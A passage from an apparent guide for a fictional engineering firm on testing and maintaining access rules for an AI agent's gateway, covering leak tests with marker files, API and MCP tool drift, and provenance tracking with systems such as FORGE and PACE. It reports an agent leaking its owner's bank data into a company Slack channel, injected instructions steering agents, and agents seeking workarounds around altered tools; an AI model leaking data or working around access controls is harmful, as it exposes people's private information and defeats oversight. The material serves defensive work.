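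The same researchers built PolicySummarizer, which combines a language model with exact methods. It first calculates a pattern that matches exactly the files a policy allows people to reach. Such a pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model rewrites it in a shorter form. The software then counts the file names that match each pattern, up to a fixed length, and calculates their similarity:

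similarity = names that match both patterns / names that match at least one

A score of 1 means the patterns agree on every name counted. If the score is below a threshold the user chooses, the software discards the short pattern and returns the exact one. In one example, the software reduced more than 4,000 characters to a pattern for the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another, with a score of 1.

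Summaries of 746 policies from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud scored 0.93 on average, but 27 of the 546 AWS summaries had essentially nothing in common with the exact pattern. Even a summary that scores 0.99 could leave out the one folder that matters. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 when security is important.

The researchers also tested whether PolicySummarizer's summaries helped people. In the hardest task, 41 participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, and had to say whether anyone had lost access. The share who answered correctly rose from 39% with the original policy text to 93% with PolicySummarizer. Everyone used the original text first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but the researchers estimated that practice alone would have raised the share to no more than about 70%.

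PolicySummarizer currently describes which files people can reach, but not who those people are. Larkfield needs both, so it would still have to use Access Analyzer or a list of each file's readers.

### Testing the tests

Rules that give the same answer every time can still be incomplete, and Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge this of their system, ToolGuardian.

ToolGuardian also checks whether an agent may make a call during a task, and it gave the correct result in all 20 test scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they treat this as evidence that the software follows its specification, not that the specification is complete. They recommend several kinds of further testing, which Larkfield could use as follows.

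**Rule coverage** means checking that every rule determines the result of at least one test. If no test involves a contractor, for example, nobody knows whether the contractor exception works.

**Mutation testing** means deliberately damaging a rule to see whether any test fails. For example, the administrator could delete the condition in the Drive rule that limits clients to reading. The rule would then let the agent give a client permission to edit a report. None of the twelve cases in Larkfield's case table involves editing, so all twelve would still pass, and the administrator would know to add a case that tests it.

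Similarly, the researchers removed the logic for sequences of actions from one version of their rules. All 12 scenarios with a single action still passed, but four of the eight with several actions failed. A test set of only single-action scenarios would have missed these failures.

**Independently written scenarios** come from someone who hasn't seen the rules. At Larkfield this could be the project manager, who knows that clients sometimes forward invitations or ask for a draft early. The administrator is likely to write tests for situations the rules already handle.

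The researchers also recommend formal statements for the most important requirements, which a solver can check for every request instead of a few examples.

### Trying to share a marker file

Even rules that have been proved correct can go unenforced if someone has left the gateway in log-only mode or attached a policy to the wrong account. The most direct check is to try to share a harmless file externally through the live services.

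The administrator creates a marker file containing a long random string, and gives it the same label and location as a protected client file. Without the label, the rules might treat the marker as public and the test would reveal nothing about protected files. The administrator also needs test accounts outside the organisation on each service, such as a personal Google account and an AWS account that belongs to no organisation. The test then has four steps:

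1. Try to share the marker by one of the routes on the list, such as a folder move, a forwarded email or a public repository.
2. Search for the random string from the outside account.
3. Search again after 24 hours, because some settings and copying jobs take time to have an effect.
4. Record the result and undo any change.

If both staff and the agent can use a route, the administrator should test it separately for each, because staff use a browser, which bypasses the gateway. To test the agent's access, it is better to send the tool call directly with the agent's credentials than to ask the agent in English to share a file. The model might decline, which would make a gap in the rules look closed. The agent's computer may also hold tokens that let the agent call an API directly, so the administrator should test that too.

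A test that never finds a leak may be broken. To rule this out, the administrator can turn off one rule for a test folder and confirm that the outside account can then read the marker. Permitted actions, such as sending a client its own issued report, also need testing to check that the rules don't block them.

### How much sixty trials can prove

Each listed route can involve many combinations of file, sender and recipient, so Larkfield can't test them all. It can instead test a random sample to estimate how often the rules fail.

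Suppose a share *p* of the combinations would leak the marker. The chance that *n* independent random trials all find no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound after 60 clean trials, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If more than about 5% of the combinations leaked, 60 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. At this 95% confidence level, the upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If one of the 60 trials leaks, the bound rises to about 7.7%, and the administrator must fix the fault before testing again with a new sample.

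A 5% failure rate may still be too high if an agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the rule, at least one of five attempts would get through about 23% of the time. Repeating the same call 60 times would tell us very little about the failure rate, because a fixed rule will usually give the same answer each time.

The bound applies only to combinations that the administrator could have drawn. The administrator and a colleague found 37 operations and estimated that about three more were missing from both lists. The missing operations could not be drawn, so the trials provide no evidence about them, no matter how many trials are run.

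Random selection can also miss operations that are on the list. If each trial picks one of the 37 at random, each operation has a 19% chance of never coming up in 60 trials, so about seven would probably go untested. Larkfield should therefore test every listed operation at least once, then run the random trials to look for unexpected combinations.

### Acceptance checklist

Larkfield can start relying on the rules when all of the following are true:

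- [ ] Every rule passes the validator and matches at least one possible request.
- [ ] For S3 and the gateway, a solver proves that outsiders can't read protected data except under E, and that staff can still do their work. "Unknown" counts as a failure.
- [ ] Someone who didn't write the formal statement has compared it with every sentence of the intention.
- [ ] The live services give the director's answer in all twelve original cases and in new cases from someone who hasn't seen the rules.
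- [ ] Every rule decides at least one test, and deliberately damaging a rule makes a test fail.
- [ ] The marker stays unreadable from outside by every listed route, both immediately and after 24 hours.
- [ ] The marker does leak when the administrator turns off a rule for the control test.
- [ ] At least 60 random trials find no leak, and the record states which combinations the administrator sampled.
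- [ ] The gateway is enforcing its rules, and Access Analyzer is on in every Region that holds data.
- [ ] The director has seen the estimate of unlisted operations and accepts that the tests don't cover them.

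## Keeping the rules correct when APIs change

Larkfield's rules could pass every item on the acceptance checklist and have a gap a few days later, because providers can change their services at any time. A provider might add an operation that no rule mentions, offer an old operation under a new version or name, or change what an operation does, so that a call the agent has sent many times has a new effect. Additions and new names usually appear in the API description, but an operation's effect can change without any change to the description.

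### New operations

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on groups of servers, had a gap of this kind in 2023. It runs each program in a container, which it starts from an image (a packaged copy of the program and its files). An optional plugin lets administrators restrict which images people can use. Kubernetes later introduced "ephemeral" containers, temporary ones that engineers can add beside a running program to investigate a fault. Zhang (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2727*, warned that people might be able to start these containers from images that the plugin should have blocked.

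Administrators had to follow the advisories or test the restriction on each kind of container to find the gap, because their lists of approved images were correct and rereading them would not have revealed it. The flaw affected only installations that used both the plugin and ephemeral containers. The Kubernetes team rated it medium severity and released fixes for four versions. In the advisory, the team also told administrators where to look for restricted images that were already running. Larkfield would likewise need to look for existing access after closing a gap, because a new rule doesn't remove access that someone gained before it existed.

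New permissions can also come from rules that somebody else maintains. AWS offers "managed policies", ready-made sets of permissions that customers attach to users, groups and roles. Customers can't edit these policies, but AWS can, and its changes apply everywhere the policy is attached. AWS is most likely to edit a policy when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one.

One of these policies, AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*, was at version 185 after an edit on 18 May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July. Suppose Larkfield's director had agreed to let an outside auditor inspect the firm's AWS settings, and the administrator had used this policy to grant access. During those nine weeks, the auditor would have gained permission for at least 15 more read operations, including 14 for AgentCore, the product that contains AWS's agent gateway. Nobody at Larkfield would have changed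 anything, and comparing the firm's own rule files would have shown no difference, because they contain only the policy's name.

The policy can also allow new operations without a change in its version number, because it includes wildcards such as "athena:Get\*". AWS recommends that customers write narrower policies for their own needs, and Larkfield should do so for any outsider and for its agent.

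Automatic edits can be useful, though. Larkfield uses Access Analyzer to find outside access, and AWS has repeatedly extended the analyzer's own managed policy to let it examine more kinds of resource, such as a new type of S3 bucket in December 2023.

### How long a new operation stays open

The danger from additions depends on how quickly someone reviews them. Suppose Larkfield allowed every operation that no rule forbade. Its five providers together add two operations a month that could share data, and each one waits half a month on average for a review. Then:

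average number unreviewed = additions per month × months each one waits = 2 × 0.5 = 1

On average, one route to external sharing is open that nobody at Larkfield has considered. This average follows from Little's law, which holds however irregularly the additions arrive. If they arrive independently and each waits exactly half a month, at least one is open about 63% of the time (1 − e⁻¹).

Larkfield can't control how many operations its providers add, but it can review them sooner. If the administrator reviews each addition within a day, the average number awaiting review falls to about 0.07, and at least one is waiting only about 6% of the time.

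The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises every dangerous addition. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten, the 24 additions in a year leave 2.4 operations open indefinitely, which is more than the backlog of one. Faster reviews would not fix this, and could make it worse if they were careless.

With default deny, the same backlog delays work instead of exposing data.

### Old operations under new versions

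Providers often keep an old version of an API running beside a new one so that existing programs continue to work. A rule written for one version may miss the same action in another.

Kubernetes lets administrators choose how to handle this. *MatchResources* gives the example of a "deployment", an object that describes a program to run and how many copies of it to keep. Programs may be able to change deployments through three API versions (apps/v1, apps/v1beta1 and extensions/v1beta1), but an administrator's rule might name only apps/v1.

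| Version the request uses | With "Exact" matching | With "Equivalent" matching |
|---|---|---|
| apps/v1 | Kubernetes checks the rule | Kubernetes checks the rule |
| apps/v1beta1 | The request skips the rule | Kubernetes converts the request to apps/v1, then checks the rule |
| extensions/v1beta1 | The request skips the rule | Kubernetes converts the request to apps/v1, then checks the rule |

"Equivalent" is now the default, but one family of rules used "Exact" by default until it moved from a trial version of its API to the final one, according to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*. The same move changed the default for when the program that checks the rule fails to respond, so Kubernetes now refuses the request instead of letting it through. An administrator who copied a rule to the new version without setting either option would therefore have got a stricter rule from the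 same text. Other changes to defaults can make a rule weaker.

Wikimedia prepared for a change like this on Toolforge, its hosting service for volunteers' programs. A Kubernetes upgrade would offer Ingress, which directs web traffic to programs, under a new API version. Wikimedia planned to update its access check before the upgrade and set the matching to "Equivalent". Updating the check first avoids a period when the new version works but the check doesn't cover it.

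"Equivalent" matching works because Kubernetes can convert a deployment from one version to another. Larkfield's gateway can't do this for Google Drive's two API versions or SharePoint's two APIs, so someone has to write the conversions. They must translate values as well as names, because Drive's search setting is reversed between its two versions. If a version has no conversion, the gateway should refuse calls that use that version.

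Agent tools change names too. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several tools for reviewing proposed code changes into one called "pull\_request\_review\_write", whose "method" argument selects the operation. Rules that named the old tools would no longer match. A "forbid" rule would therefore stop nothing. If a "permit" rule stopped matching, default deny would make the agent's calls fail, and someone would notice. The administrator would then be tempted to put the new name in the old rule, which would allow every method, including ones Larkfield had never approved. The new rule needs to list the permitted methods as well as the tool's name.

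### The same call with a different effect

Suppose an engineer asks Larkfield's agent to create a GitHub repository for a new project. The agent uses version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, which makes a repository private unless the "private" argument is false, so the agent sends only a name. The gateway holds the call for a person to approve. Meanwhile, an administrator rolls the server back to version 1.3 because of a problem with 1.4. Version 1.3 makes a repository public if the "private" argument is missing. The person approves the call, and the server creates a public repository.

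*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes "schema-epoch drift", in which an agent writes a tool call in one epoch but the call runs in another, where it has a different security effect. An epoch is the tool description that the model saw, together with the software and settings behind it. The call is valid in both epochs, so checking its name and arguments won't reveal the change.

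GitHub changed the default to private because agents and automated workflows could unintentionally publish source code, configuration and a project's history by omitting an optional argument, as the contributor SamMorrowDrums (2026) explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*. GitHub accepted the change on 15 June 2026 and published version 1.4.0 two days later (GitHub, 2026).

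Kim and Kang ran unmodified releases of this server and three others and recorded what each did with the same call. For GitHub and Azure, they captured the outgoing requests locally, so they didn't create any real repositories or cloud resources.

| Server and call | Older version | Newer version | Did the relevant tool description change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: create a repository, with "private" left out | Public | Private | Yes |
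| Azure: create a resource, with the network setting left out | Open to public networks | Closed to public networks | Yes |
| A reference server for Git, the version-control tool: compare files, with an unsafe argument | Writes a file | Refuses | No |
| DBHub: change a database in read-only mode | Changes it | Refuses | No |

The last two rows matter most for maintenance, because a script that compared tool descriptions every day would have reported no change. In another test, a call's result changed with the session, without a new default or a bug fix. A call to list tasks, with no arguments, returned an empty list in the original session. After a reconnection to a different session, the same call returned a task from that session in all three trials.

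Ordinary operations were enough to cause the drift. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of the GitHub server and sent each call to a copy at random. Every call that the model had written for the new version but that reached an old copy requested a public repository. Keeping each session on one copy prevented the mismatch. In a separate test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool, they changed the tool's default while calls were waiting for approval. All 12 held calls had the new effect, which nobody had approved.

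Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. In one trial, instructions led the model to state safe arguments explicitly, but 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a different server release from the one whose description the model had read. This can happen because other software, not the model, chooses which copy of the server receives the call.

### Tying a call to the version it was written for

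Kim and Kang propose a method called formation-consistent dispatch. It works as follows:

1. When the model writes a call, the agent's software saves the tool description the model saw and a signed record of the exact version and settings behind it.
2. The record can also name one replacement version, provided that its effects on this particular call stay within what the firm approved.
3. When the call is ready to run, the gateway sends it to the original version if that version still accepts calls.
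4. The gateway can use the named replacement only after the original has finished all its work and retired.
5. If neither is available, the gateway refuses the call. The agent must write a new one and get any approval again.

To decide whether a replacement is acceptable, the software predicts its effects from its source code. The method is safe if:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects

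The symbol ⊆ means everything on the left is also on the right. Software checks that the predicted effects are within the approved ones. The claim that the prediction includes every actual effect depends on a "profile", a description of the relevant code that people must write and review for each tool.

In the main test, the model wrote six calls for version 1.4 of the GitHub server, three with "private" set to true and three with it left out. The researchers then retired version 1.4 and offered version 1.3 as the replacement.

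| Policy for the waiting calls | Completed with "private" set to true | Completed with "private" left out | Calls that need writing and approving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Refuse the replacement for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Accept the replacement for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

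The new method avoided the public repositories and kept the harmless calls. But accepting only the original version was just as safe, so the new method's only benefit was needing three fewer approvals.

Four profiles also worked unchanged on 29 of the 32 other releases the researchers tried. In the other three, the relevant code had moved, so the system sent them to a person. The researchers had chosen releases around known changes in behaviour, so another selection could give a different rate. On a group of cloud servers, the extra checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call.

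The method assumes that the host, gateway and version records are trustworthy, and that someone has declared every setting and dependency that can alter what a call does. These assumptions are realistic for an MCP server that a firm runs itself, but Larkfield can't inspect Slack's source code or know which copy of Slack's software will answer a request.

For a firm of Larkfield's size, a simpler rule is probably enough. The gateway records the server's version when it holds a call. If the version has changed by the time someone approves the call, the gateway discards it and prompts the agent to write it again. If the gateway holds about ten calls a day, repeating a few of them after an update adds little work.

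### How often MCP tools change

Several studies in 2026 measured change in MCP, but they counted quite different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official public registry of MCP servers in August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the names stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers must have had a rewritten description, since 36.4% of the 8,900 did. A rewrite may only have corrected a typo.

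The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves. Still, if a new company runs the host, the agent could start sending client files to an outsider Larkfield has never approved, and every rule that names the server would still match.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so these figures don't measure how often the tools changed. For the same reason, Larkfield can't use the registry to check whether a server has added a sharing tool. It has to request the current tool list from each server.

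*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 servers through 9,273 published versions and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. "Modified" includes changes to a tool's description or arguments, so many of these changes would have had no effect on who could read a file. The total covers each server's whole published history and isn't a monthly rate.

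*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry over 89 days. About 11.9% of servers' records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of servers' descriptions did. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, or about 10% if servers new to the registry are counted. Most servers had no history of changes to rank them by. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes and checking the whole registry periodically. A firm with only five servers can check all of them for changes every day.

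### Changes that descriptions don't show

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks, without changing the pinned version of any server. The responses of seven tools changed beyond the variation they had shown at the start. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and one recommended pages of AWS documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation, because the servers allowed a range of versions for a supporting library and the newer version worded its error messages differently. None of the changes was evidence of an attack, but the study shows that a tool's responses can change even when its server's version is pinned.

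ProbeID can also detect such changes. It stores a trusted tool's responses to test requests, or probes. Later it sends a secret random selection of the same probes, ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new responses differ. If the difference is too large, it blocks the tool. In a trial where the researchers secretly swapped some of an agent's tools for altered ones, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by wrong results from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes did not test the altered behaviour.

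This method would find few sharing problems at Larkfield. ProbeID would accept a tool that returned "file saved" exactly as before while also sending a copy to an outsider. Probing also runs the tool, so the researchers limit it to operations that only read data or run in an isolated test environment. Larkfield still needs the marker file and an outside account to find a change in who can read a file.

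MCP itself also changed in July 2026, when a new version removed the opening exchange in which an agent's software and a server agree on how to communicate. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 1,000 web addresses from the registry in October and November. Among servers whose form of the protocol they could identify, the share that responded only to the older form fell from 79.7% to 72.9%, partly because some servers had become unreachable. Of the 422 older servers they could classify in both months, only 27 had started to accept the new form, and 16 of those were on one domain.

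These figures measure how servers communicate, not what their tools do. They matter because a gateway that looked for the tool's name only in the July version's header might not recognise calls in the older form. Larkfield's gateway should therefore read the name from the body of any call without the header, and refuse the call if the name isn't there either.

### A maintenance routine

The different kinds of change call for different checks. Larkfield's routine could look like this:

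| When | What Larkfield does | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| On every call | Refuse unknown operations, methods and arguments | Additions that nobody has reviewed |
| On every call | Require the arguments that decide who can read the result | Changed defaults |
| Every day | Compare tool lists, API descriptions and provider-managed policies with approved copies | New, renamed or rewritten operations |
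| Before every update or rollback | Run the twelve cases and the marker tests on the version about to go live | Changed effects in software the firm runs |
| Every week | Repeat the marker tests on the live services | Changed effects in software the providers run |

For the daily comparison, a script can store a hash of each approved description. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character does. When a tool's hash changes, the gateway can block that tool until the administrator has compared the two versions, and leave the others running. The script should also record the server's web address to detect a move to another host.

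Small differences in how programs prepare the text can cause false alarms. Bharti initially got 34 false alarms in 781 comparisons, because one program removed the spaces around a description before calculating the hash and the other didn't. Using the same program for both copies avoids this.

The script should also request the tool list the same way the agent's software does. In the July version, each request includes the program's capabilities, and a server may offer different tools depending on them. When Wang and colleagues varied one such capability, the tool names matched in all 203 pairs of lists they obtained. But they compared only names, and a server could still respond differently to another capability.

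To protect against changed defaults, the gateway can require the agent to state its choice. For GitHub, Larkfield could use this Cedar rule:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"github_create_repository",
    resource
)
when {
    context.input has private &&
    context.input.private == true
};
```

The gateway refuses any call that omits "private" unless a broader "permit" rule covers it. When the agent includes the argument, the repository is private in both versions 1.3 and 1.4. In the trial with four copies of the GitHub server, including the argument kept repositories private even when a call reached an old copy.

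An explicit argument helps only if the server supports it. The older Azure server had no option for closing a resource to public networks, so it could ignore an argument meant to do that and open the resource anyway. Before relying on an argument, the administrator should check that the server version in use supports it and test the result.

### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning a tool means installing one exact version and keeping it until someone chooses another. Pinning gives Larkfield time to test an update before the agent uses it and prevents a new default from taking effect overnight, but it also keeps old faults in place.

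In all four pairs of releases that Kim and Kang compared, the newer one was safer. If Larkfield had pinned GitHub's server at version 1.3 at the start of June and never updated it, a call without the "private" argument would still create a public repository months after GitHub had corrected the default. The flaw in Kubernetes' image restriction stayed exploitable on any affected system whose administrator didn't install the fix or add another check. But these four pairs can't show that updates usually improve security, because the researchers chose releases in which a safety-related behaviour had changed, and developers had announced two of the four changes as security fixes.

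Liu and colleagues also used language models to make realistic changes to 123 servers and found that agents did worse with the altered tools. The task score of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, fell by 13.7%. An agent that struggles with an altered tool may look for a workaround.

A pin should therefore have an end date. Larkfield could install security fixes within two days, after running the affected tool's tests, and ordinary updates within two weeks. If a fix fails the tests, the administrator can turn off the tool until a safe version is available. A gateway rule can sometimes protect the firm in the meantime, as the rule for private repositories does for version 1.3.

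Rollbacks need the same care as updates. Once Larkfield has installed a security fix, it should set that version as the minimum, so that nobody rolls back to the faulty one during an unrelated outage. If a rollback is unavoidable, the administrator should first turn off any tool that was safe only because of the fix.

Pinning a server's own version may not be enough. In Chen and colleagues' study, three tools changed after a reinstallation because a supporting library was not pinned to an exact version. Larkfield should pin the libraries as well and check the hash of each package before installing it. For servers that other companies host, Kraishan suggests remembering the host from the first connection and alerting the user if it changes.

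Larkfield can't pin Google Drive, Microsoft 365 or Slack in this way. It can sometimes choose a version of a provider's API, but the provider can still alter the software behind it. For these services, the weekly marker test may be the only way to discover an unannounced change. If such changes are equally likely on any day, the test would find those it can detect after three and a half days on average and a week at most, plus a day for effects that appear only in the second search. Daily tests of the most dangerous routes, such as public links and mail forwarding, would reduce the average to about half a day.

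## Following data from one service to another

Larkfield can still share a client's data with an outsider even if every rule on its five services is correct, tested and up to date. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to read the Harbour bridge weld test results in Google Drive and tell the project's Slack channel how the tests went. The agent has permission to read the file and to post in the channel. It writes "Three of the twelve welds failed", and a supplier's engineer, who is a guest in the channel, reads it.

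The agent needs both permissions for its ordinary work, but using them together causes the breach. Google has no record of who belongs to the Slack channel, and Slack receives the sentence as plain text, with nothing linking it to a file in Drive.

Larkfield's gateway allows a Slack post only if every member of the channel has permission to read its contents. This rule is easy to apply when the agent shares a file, because the API call identifies the file. When the agent writes its own message, the gateway first has to determine where the information came from.

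### Why one call isn't enough

The same call can be harmless or a breach. In each row below, the agent posts "Three of the twelve welds failed" in the same channel.

| What the agent read | Outsider in the channel | What the intention requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that Larkfield hasn't issued | None | Allow |
| Test results that Larkfield hasn't issued | The supplier's engineer | Refuse |
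| A training leaflet that a manager has marked public | The supplier's engineer | Allow |
| A report that Larkfield has issued to the client | The client's engineer | Allow |

A fixed rule that checks only the call must treat all four cases the same way. Allowing the post misses the one breach, while refusing it blocks three acceptable posts. Looking up the channel's members distinguishes the first row from the second. But the second and third rows have the same call and members, so only the origin of the sentence can distinguish them.

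Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about email in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. An agent can safely send a message based on a public document, but using the same tool is dangerous when the message draws on both a sensitive file and a document that may contain an attacker's instructions.

Vetting a tool before anyone uses it has a similar limit. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. One version's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and another's tell it to copy a password out of the conversation. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a reviewer who examines only those can't tell which one might leak data, and can't safely exempt either from checks on its calls.

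Larkfield's tests could easily miss these combinations too, because the administrator could test every listed operation separately without testing any of them in combination. An agent that can read from and write to all five services has 25 possible pairs of source and destination. With ten services, it would have 100.

### A bank report in the company Slack

In October 2026, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac described a failure of this kind. According to *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026), Mac's agent, a Grok Bot, posted a "monthly financial audit" under his name in the executive channel of his company's Slack. The post contained his personal bank balances and a detailed list of his spending, such as card repayments and drains for a home gym. When he complained, the bot replied that it was checking the channel and would delete the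 post if it was still there.

The press accounts differ on the cause. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a roundup of mistakes by AI agents, attributes the leak to a mix-up between chat names. Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (2026) connects it to agents that shared one cloud computer. Both could be right. A shared computer can give an agent that posts to Slack access to bank data, and the agent can then send that data to the wrong chat if it confuses the names.

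A list of approved channels would probably not have prevented the post, because a founder's agent might well have good reason to post in an executive channel. Checking the sender wouldn't have helped either, since the post appeared to come from Mac. Even a rule against external sharing would have allowed it if everyone in the channel worked for the company. To block the post, a rule on destinations would have needed information showing that the text came from a personal bank account, that only Mac was meant to read it, and that the channel had other members. Using the channel's permanent identifier instead of its name would have reduced the chance of a mix-up, but only if someone had recorded which identifier belonged to the financial report.

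Storing each user's data separately inside an agent can keep one colleague's conversation out of another's, but it doesn't determine who reads a message after the agent posts it. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a related product from the same company, a bot that a whole team shares. The bot keeps separate context and memories for each person, but people can also invite it to a Slack channel where everyone sees its responses.

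All staff count as insiders under Larkfield's intention, so it would not forbid a similar post of an employee's salary in a staff channel. The director would need a second intention to forbid that. The same software could enforce both if it records who may read each item instead of labelling everything "internal" or "external".

### Older failures between services

Combinations of permissions caused security problems before companies had AI agents. *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examined third-party apps for Slack and Microsoft Teams. The platforms don't publish their source code, so the researchers worked out how apps and users could interact and then tried to exploit those interactions. Their test attacks read messages without permission and merged code into a repository without the user's approval.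 The second attack more closely resembles Larkfield's problem, because an app that could only post messages could use them to make another app act. These attacks may no longer work.

For channels that a firm shares with outsiders, Slack's *Managing rogue communications in the financial services sector* explains that administrators can stop users from uploading files and can connect software that redacts sensitive information from messages. That software has to recognise the information first. It can recognise a card number by its standard format, but "Three of the twelve welds failed" looks like any other sentence about work.

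Smart homes had a comparable problem. *Shattered Chain of Trust* (Yuan, Jia et al., 2020) examined what happens when one company's cloud lets another's control a device, such as a light or a lock. One vendor's restrictions could be lost at the other because the two had no common way to pass them on. Google Drive and Slack have the same problem with a file's list of permitted readers. Drive enforces the list whenever someone opens the file, but the list doesn't accompany a sentence that the agent writes in Slack after reading the file.

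### Labelling data by its origin

One remedy is to make the list of readers follow the data. This takes three steps:

1. **Label:** when the agent reads something, the software around the agent records where it came from.
2. **Carry:** whatever the agent produces afterwards inherits the labels of the material that may have influenced it.
3. **Check:** before each outgoing call, the software compares the labels with the people who would receive the result.

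Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, first circulated as PCAS, a system that runs outside the model and records every message, tool call and tool result as an event. It links each event to the later events it may have influenced, forming an event graph. For example, it links a tool call to its result, and a document the agent has read to anything the agent writes next. FORGE doesn't depend on why a model made a call, which is useful because a model may misunderstand its task or follow an attacker's instructions.

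Before an action runs, FORGE checks the graph against rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. For Larkfield, the rules could be:

```
Origin(e, f) :- ReadsFile(e, f).
Origin(e, f) :- DependsOn(e, x), Origin(x, f).

Deny(a) :- Outgoing(a), Origin(a, f),
           Audience(a, p), not MayRead(p, f).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule labels event *e* with file *f* if the event returned that file's contents. The second gives *e* every label of any earlier event *x* that it depends on. The last rule blocks an outgoing action *a* if it has a label *f* and would reach a person *p* who is not allowed to read *f*.

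In the Harbour bridge example, the tool result gets the label "weld tests". The Slack post depends on that result, so it gets the label too. The supplier's engineer is in the audience and has no right to read the weld tests, so FORGE would refuse the post. If the agent had written notes first and based the post on those, the second rule would have applied twice and FORGE would still have refused the post. The director's decisions enter the rules through "MayRead", so the rules come close to enforcing the result statement directly.

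FORGE's example rule is narrower because it blocks an external message only if the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input, such as a document from outside. This is a sensible defence against hidden instructions, but it can miss an honest mistake that involves no untrusted input. Larkfield's intention forbids the weld message whether or not an attacker was involved, so its rule has to leave out the untrusted-input condition.

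Missing information needs care as well. Datalog treats any fact that it can't derive as false. If nobody has recorded whether a person may read a file, "not MayRead" is true and the rule refuses the post. But if Slack doesn't return the channel's members, there are no "Audience" facts, the "Deny" rule never matches, and another rule might allow the post. Larkfield should therefore add:

```
Deny(a) :- Outgoing(a), not AudienceKnown(a).
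```

A guest may also join a channel after the agent has posted there. New members can usually read earlier messages, so the software should treat an invitation as an outgoing call that carries the labels of everything already in the channel.

Given a finite set of facts, Datalog always finishes and gives one answer. Palumbo and colleagues make clear that this guarantee is not sufficient. The software must also intercept every action before it takes effect, the facts must be accurate, and the rules must express what the user wants. FORGE can translate English instructions into Datalog, but if the translation permits a breach, FORGE will permit it too.

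On AgentDojo, which tests agents against hidden instructions, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing information-tracking method and let the agent complete substantially more of its ordinary tasks. By contrast, NOMOS's strict limits on where values came from had blocked most of the ordinary Slack tasks on the same benchmark. AgentDojo measures resistance to attacks, though, so it doesn't show how often FORGE would catch an agent that accidentally chose the wrong channel.

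### Checking the request as well

PACE combines origin tracking with a check on what the user asked for. It handles each tool call in four phases:

1. **Propose:** PACE freezes the call's arguments so that the agent can't change them, adds the call to a graph of earlier events, and lists the effects the call would have.
2. **Cut and certify:** it looks for a path from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, and works out the cheapest way to break that path. It also checks whether the user's request authorises each effect.
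3. **Enforce:** it applies the decision, which may mean changing the call or blocking it.
4. **Finalize:** it records the outcome for use in later decisions.

PACE can't undo a call that has already run, so it can break a path only at the new call. For the authorisation check, it turns the user's request into a permission with limits such as purpose, resources, arguments and expiry. Text written by the model can't extend that permission, so a hidden instruction to email a stranger doesn't authorise the agent to do so.

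Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 sets of results and tied for the lowest in another 14. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points compared with no defence. In a smaller test, an attack that adapted to the defence reached none of 30 targets outside the user's authority. Even if those targets had been a random sample, the attack's true success rate could still be up to about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

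These figures come from a more permissive version of PACE than the one with the formal guarantee. The guaranteed version keeps every required break in place and checks the final call again. The version in the experiments can restore a call that the path check would have blocked, and can repair a call without rechecking it. So the experiments don't show how much work the guaranteed version would disrupt.

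When Li and colleagues removed parts of PACE and compared 1,167 paired cases, they attributed most of the security gain to checking effects against the request. This matters to Larkfield because that check, like PAuth, can stop a hijacked agent but not a careless request such as the engineer's in the Harbour bridge example. Only tracking the data itself could catch that kind of request.

### Labels that spread and labels that disappear

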